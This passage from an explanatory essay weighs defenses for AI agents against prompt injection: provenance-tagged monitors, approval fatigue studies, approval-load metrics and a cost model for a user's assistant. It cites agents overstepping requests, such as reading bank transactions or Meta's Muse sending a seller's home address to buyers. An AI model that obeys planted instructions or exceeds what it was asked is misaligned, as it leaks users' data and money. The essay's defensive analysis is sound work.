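The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could distinguish the two situations from the text alone. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never look alike. At a distance of 0, a monitor must allow payments to legitimate and forged accounts at the same rate. At 0.2, a monitor that allows 95% of payments to legitimate accounts must also allow at least 75% of payments to forged ones.

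Their remedy is to give the monitor a record of who wrote the text. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each of the user's messages when it arrives and carries the messages through compaction unchanged. The agent still reads the summary, but the monitor bases its permissions only on the tagged messages. If a tagged message is missing, altered or out of order, the monitor permits nothing. Fei and colleagues prove that an attacker can then block the permissions but can't change what they allow. In 40 attacked runs, no attack succeeded while the agent was reading the summary.

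This proof has assumptions too. The agent must have no access to the keys that create the tags, and anything the user pastes into a message counts as the user's own words. If Alice tells her assistant to pay whatever account the notice gives, her words don't identify the account, so the limit on telling forged notices from real ones applies again.

### Approval without reading

Several of these designs ask the user to decide when the software can't. Meta has acknowledged that users may confirm a warning blindly, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research on browser warnings that supports this concern.

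An agent that works across websites would produce many requests for approval. Parker gives the example of an ordinary task in which an agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and puts them in a shopping cart on another site. SOPGuard would have to interrupt this task because the ingredients come from a different origin. Its labels record where data came from but not how sensitive it is, so flour and an account number trigger the same kind of warning. Adding a secrecy label, as FIDES does, would avoid the warning about flour, but someone would then have to decide what is secret on every site.

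Chrome can instead ask the user to take over and complete a payment, which makes it harder to approve something by reflex. With a yes-or-no question, Alice might approve ten harmless transfers in an evening and then approve an eleventh, which contains her account number, without reading it. The drawback of taking over is that the user has to do some of the work they wanted to delegate.

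## When is reduced risk good enough?

Alice could reasonably use an assistant that might leak her account number if leaks are rare and the assistant saves her enough work. She could also reasonably refuse. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how many tasks each version of the assistant completes, how often it leaks, and how much harm a leak would do.

### What each choice costs

An agent with a safety guarantee completes fewer tasks, uses more computing power and takes more work to maintain. CaMeL, for example, solved fewer of AgentDojo's tasks than an undefended agent and used almost three times as many tokens. The extra maintenance is harder to measure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a sandbox, which closes a program off from the rest of the computer and the network, "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

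Developers can have a model label what each tool can do, but the model makes mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 read the descriptions of 120 tools and label what each could do, such as spend money or delete something. Yan then simulated users who had banned one kind of action. The labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

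An agent with filters stays more useful, but someone has to monitor it for as long as it runs. David C advises companies to log enough to recognise an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They recommend recording at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the alarms, and the riskiest agents are already running during that time. An alarm can stop further leaks, but the attacker still has any data they have already read.

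The user also pays, by having to approve the agent's riskier actions.

### Counting approvals as well as tasks

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the usual tests are unfair to deterministic defences. Those tests count the tasks a protected agent completes without human help and compare the total with that of an undefended agent that may do anything. But companies rarely let an agent take consequential actions unchecked. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, asks its user to approve any tool call that does more than read. A fair comparison would count how often each agent interrupts its user.

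Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. For each task, let v be the number of tool calls that need a person's approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes:

*load = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ, for m completed tasks.*

The second measure, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals per task. TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when the user will answer any number of requests.

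The table gives their results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

| Agent | Approvals, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

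Prudentia, the version of FIDES that gives the planner information about the rules, needed about one seventh as many approvals as the agent that always asks, and it completed more tasks. The benefit depends on how well the model plans with the rules in mind. With o3-mini, an older model, approvals fell by a factor of 2.9. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 61.4% of the tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the agent that always asks.

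Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user about data instead of actions. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential tool call. When an ordinary labelled agent reads the email, its conversation becomes untrusted, so it has to ask for approval ten times. Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email as trustworthy and then do all ten tasks. That one answer matters more, because if the email hides an eleventh instruction, the endorsement covers that instruction too.

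On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the agent that always asks needed between 1 and 3.65 per task. But users in WASP only ask the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and it can do both without reading what strangers wrote. Alice's hotel search would require far more approvals.

Achieving this saving also makes the agent more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the simplest labelled agent, though never more than about six cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

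These results assume that the user approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one. If users often get this wrong, an agent that relies on approvals is less safe than the comparison implies, which strengthens the case for deterministic checks. But their mistakes also weaken any deterministic design that asks the user to decide when a check fails.

### How well people judge approval requests

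Anthropic has published the largest test of whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, and has an interest in the result because it offers an automatic alternative. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who were working on code with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

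The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers worked in a mock project where a bad command could not hurt them, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own files or money. But in real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they can be critical when they stop to read.

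Yan's study is closer to Alice's situation. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. That is much better than 13.6%, but the agent was overstepping on its own, whereas an attacker would try to make a request look routine. Even without an attacker, 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent read private messages.

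Yan's results suggest that fewer requests don't lead to more careful answers. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. These participants saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Overall, they blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. The groups differed in more than the number of requests, so this doesn't prove that fewer requests cause worse answers, but it is a reason to doubt that Prudentia's users would judge its few requests well.

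People may not notice that they are overseeing an agent badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing its silent defects. Seeing more detail about the agent's work doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked a full list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

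Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain the information a person needs to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about tasks with several steps. In Alice's refund email, for example, the hotel's address and a planted one look alike. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval requests could label each piece of data with its source, since an attacker can't alter the labels.

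### Alice's assistant in three versions

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these costs compare. Suppose Alice gives her assistant 1,000 tasks a year, and each completed task is worth $1 to her. Twice a year, a task leads the assistant to a page built to steal her data. She can choose among three versions:

- **The open agent** uses her accounts and the live web, and relies on training and filters. One hostile page in 100 succeeds.
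- **The fenced agent** has the same access and filters, but its monitor blocks all sending after the agent reads a stranger's page. One hostile page in 2,000 succeeds, because of a bug or a wrong label.
- **The locked-down agent** can't use her accounts and reads only stored copies of pages.

| | Open agent | Fenced agent | Locked-down agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed a year | 900 | 700 | 400 |
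| Expected leaks from her accounts a year | 0.02 (one in 50 years) | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) | 0 |
| Worst possible disclosure | Everything in her accounts | Everything in her accounts, if the monitor fails | Whatever she typed into the chat |

The fence makes a leak much less likely, but if the monitor fails, Alice can lose as much as she would with the open agent. The locked-down agent limits how much she can lose, though a flaw like the one TechRadar reported in Lockdown Mode can still expose what she typed.

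If a leak would cost Alice L dollars, the yearly value of each version is:

*Open: 900 − 0.02L*

*Fenced: 700 − 0.001L*

*Locked-down: 400*

The open and fenced agents are equally good when 200 = 0.019L, so L is about $10,500. The fenced and locked-down agents are equally good when 300 = 0.001L, so L is $300,000.

| Cost of a leak | Open agent | Fenced agent | Locked-down agent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
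| $500 (an account number she can replace) | $890 | $699.50 | $400 | Open |
| $50,000 (access to her savings) | −$100 | $650 | $400 | Fenced |
| $1,000,000 (her employer's trade secrets) | −$19,100 | −$300 | $400 | Locked-down |

The first threshold depends heavily on the open agent's 1% failure rate. If hostile pages succeeded 60% of the time, about as often as Rehberger's attack on auto mode, she could expect 1.2 leaks a year, and the fenced agent would be better for any secret worth more than about $170, including her account number.

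The threshold also depends on how common hostile pages are. If Alice met only one every ten years, and the open agent still failed 1% of the time, that agent would be the better choice for secrets worth up to about $210,000. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how often attacks occur.

Approvals could undo much of the fence's benefit. Suppose that instead of refusing to send the data, the monitor asked Alice for approval. If she caught malicious requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, about 0.017 leaks a year would get past her, almost as many as with the open agent. If she caught them as often as the people in Yan's study who approved every action, the figure would be about 0.008. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per request, so 100 requests a year would take her only about 13 minutes.

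An average also doesn't show how bad a single loss could be. If a leak would ruin Alice, she may prefer the locked-down agent even where the calculation favours another. A company with a million customers like Alice has to consider that the open agent would leak about 20,000 people's data in an average year, possibly all through the same web page.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The main participants in this debate agree that training and filters leave some risk of prompt injection, but they disagree about who should accept that risk and for what.

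Willison advises against combining the lethal trifecta in one agent. To answer his objection, a defence would have to hold for every input, as parameterised queries do; a lower attack success rate wouldn't be enough. In July, Willison (2026) quoted, without comment, Anthropic's Boris Cherny saying that Claude Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully". By September, the stronger Shade attacker had succeeded in most of its coding attempts against that model running without probes. The rule that "the model is never the control", from guidance summarised by Help Net Security, supports Willison's position.

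David C, at the NCSC, tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every reasonable precaution. He asks designers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and to use ordinary code to limit what those tools can do. He also likes a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's page, Alice's assistant could do only what the stranger could do. He concludes that if the remaining risk is still too high, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

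A new kind of model that enforced a boundary between instructions and data would count against this view.

Kolluri and colleagues want deterministic checks to come first, with a person deciding only what the checks can't. They still expect some approvals to be needed, because a model can misunderstand a task even when no attacker is involved. Their case depends on asking the user for fewer approvals, so the strongest evidence against it would be a realistic set of tasks that still required many. With GPT-5, FIDES already needed about as many approvals as the simpler labelled agent, although it completed more tasks. Open-ended browsing would be a harder test than any they ran.

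Google combines deterministic and probabilistic defences because it assumes any layer can miss something. Evidence from ordinary use could give it reason to loosen its deterministic rules if they blocked too many legitimate tasks, or to tighten them if every layer missed a leak.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and thinks it is unlikely ever to be eliminated completely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. An OpenAI post described in @IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法 OpenAIが解説* (2026) suggests treating an agent like a customer service worker. Some callers will fool the worker, so the employer limits how many refunds the worker can give. OpenAI also labels its riskier features and offers Lockdown Mode to people who need more protection. It says most users don't need that protection, but a wave of thefts from ordinary users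 would show that this is wrong.

Anthropic uses several layers of defense to try to lower the attack success rate, but doesn't regard a low rate as a solution. In late 2025, it called even a 1% rate a "meaningful risk". Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, much like the calculation for Alice. It adds that people lose more by not using agents as agents become more capable. The same reasoning can lead to a decision not to release a model, as it did in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it could do too much damage. Evidence that a product's possible damage can't be limited would therefore count against releasing it, even if attacks rarely succeed.

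### Agents that work while the user is away

In autumn 2026, several companies launched personal agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots as "always-on agents", each with its own computer and access to the apps its user connects. Users can set custom rules, and a separate check reviews actions before a dot takes them. On 2 December, OpenAI gave Dots the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it.

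OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built sign-in methods that keep the password from the model. For Duet, Anthropic's always-on agent, the user types the password into a form that encrypts it and sends it straight to the browser. A planted instruction can't make a model reveal a password it has never received. But an attacker may not need the password, because the agent stays signed in until the session expires, and anyone who takes control of it during that time can use the account, as Brave did with Comet.

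Other secrets get weaker protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic instructs Duet never to share a full bank account number, even if the user asks, and runs a classifier on outgoing messages. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may miss sensitive information. Alice's account number would therefore depend on two probabilistic defences. Duet is not allowed to move money between bank accounts, even with the user's approval. Anthropic says it limits the number of approval requests because too many "teach people to tap through them".

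An always-on agent completes more tasks but also reads more pages. If both rose tenfold, Alice's thresholds would stay the same, because the benefits and the expected losses would grow together. If the agent browsed unprompted and most of that browsing did little for her, the risk would grow faster than the benefit, and she should switch to the fenced agent even for less valuable secrets.

She would also see fewer of the agent's decisions, so she might grant permission in advance. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Meta's agent Muse to sell some belongings online, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. No attacker was involved. Robb had expected Muse to check with him first, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". Google's Gemini agent is designed to ask again before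 a high-impact action even if the user has chosen "Always allow", but another AI agent decides which actions are high-impact.
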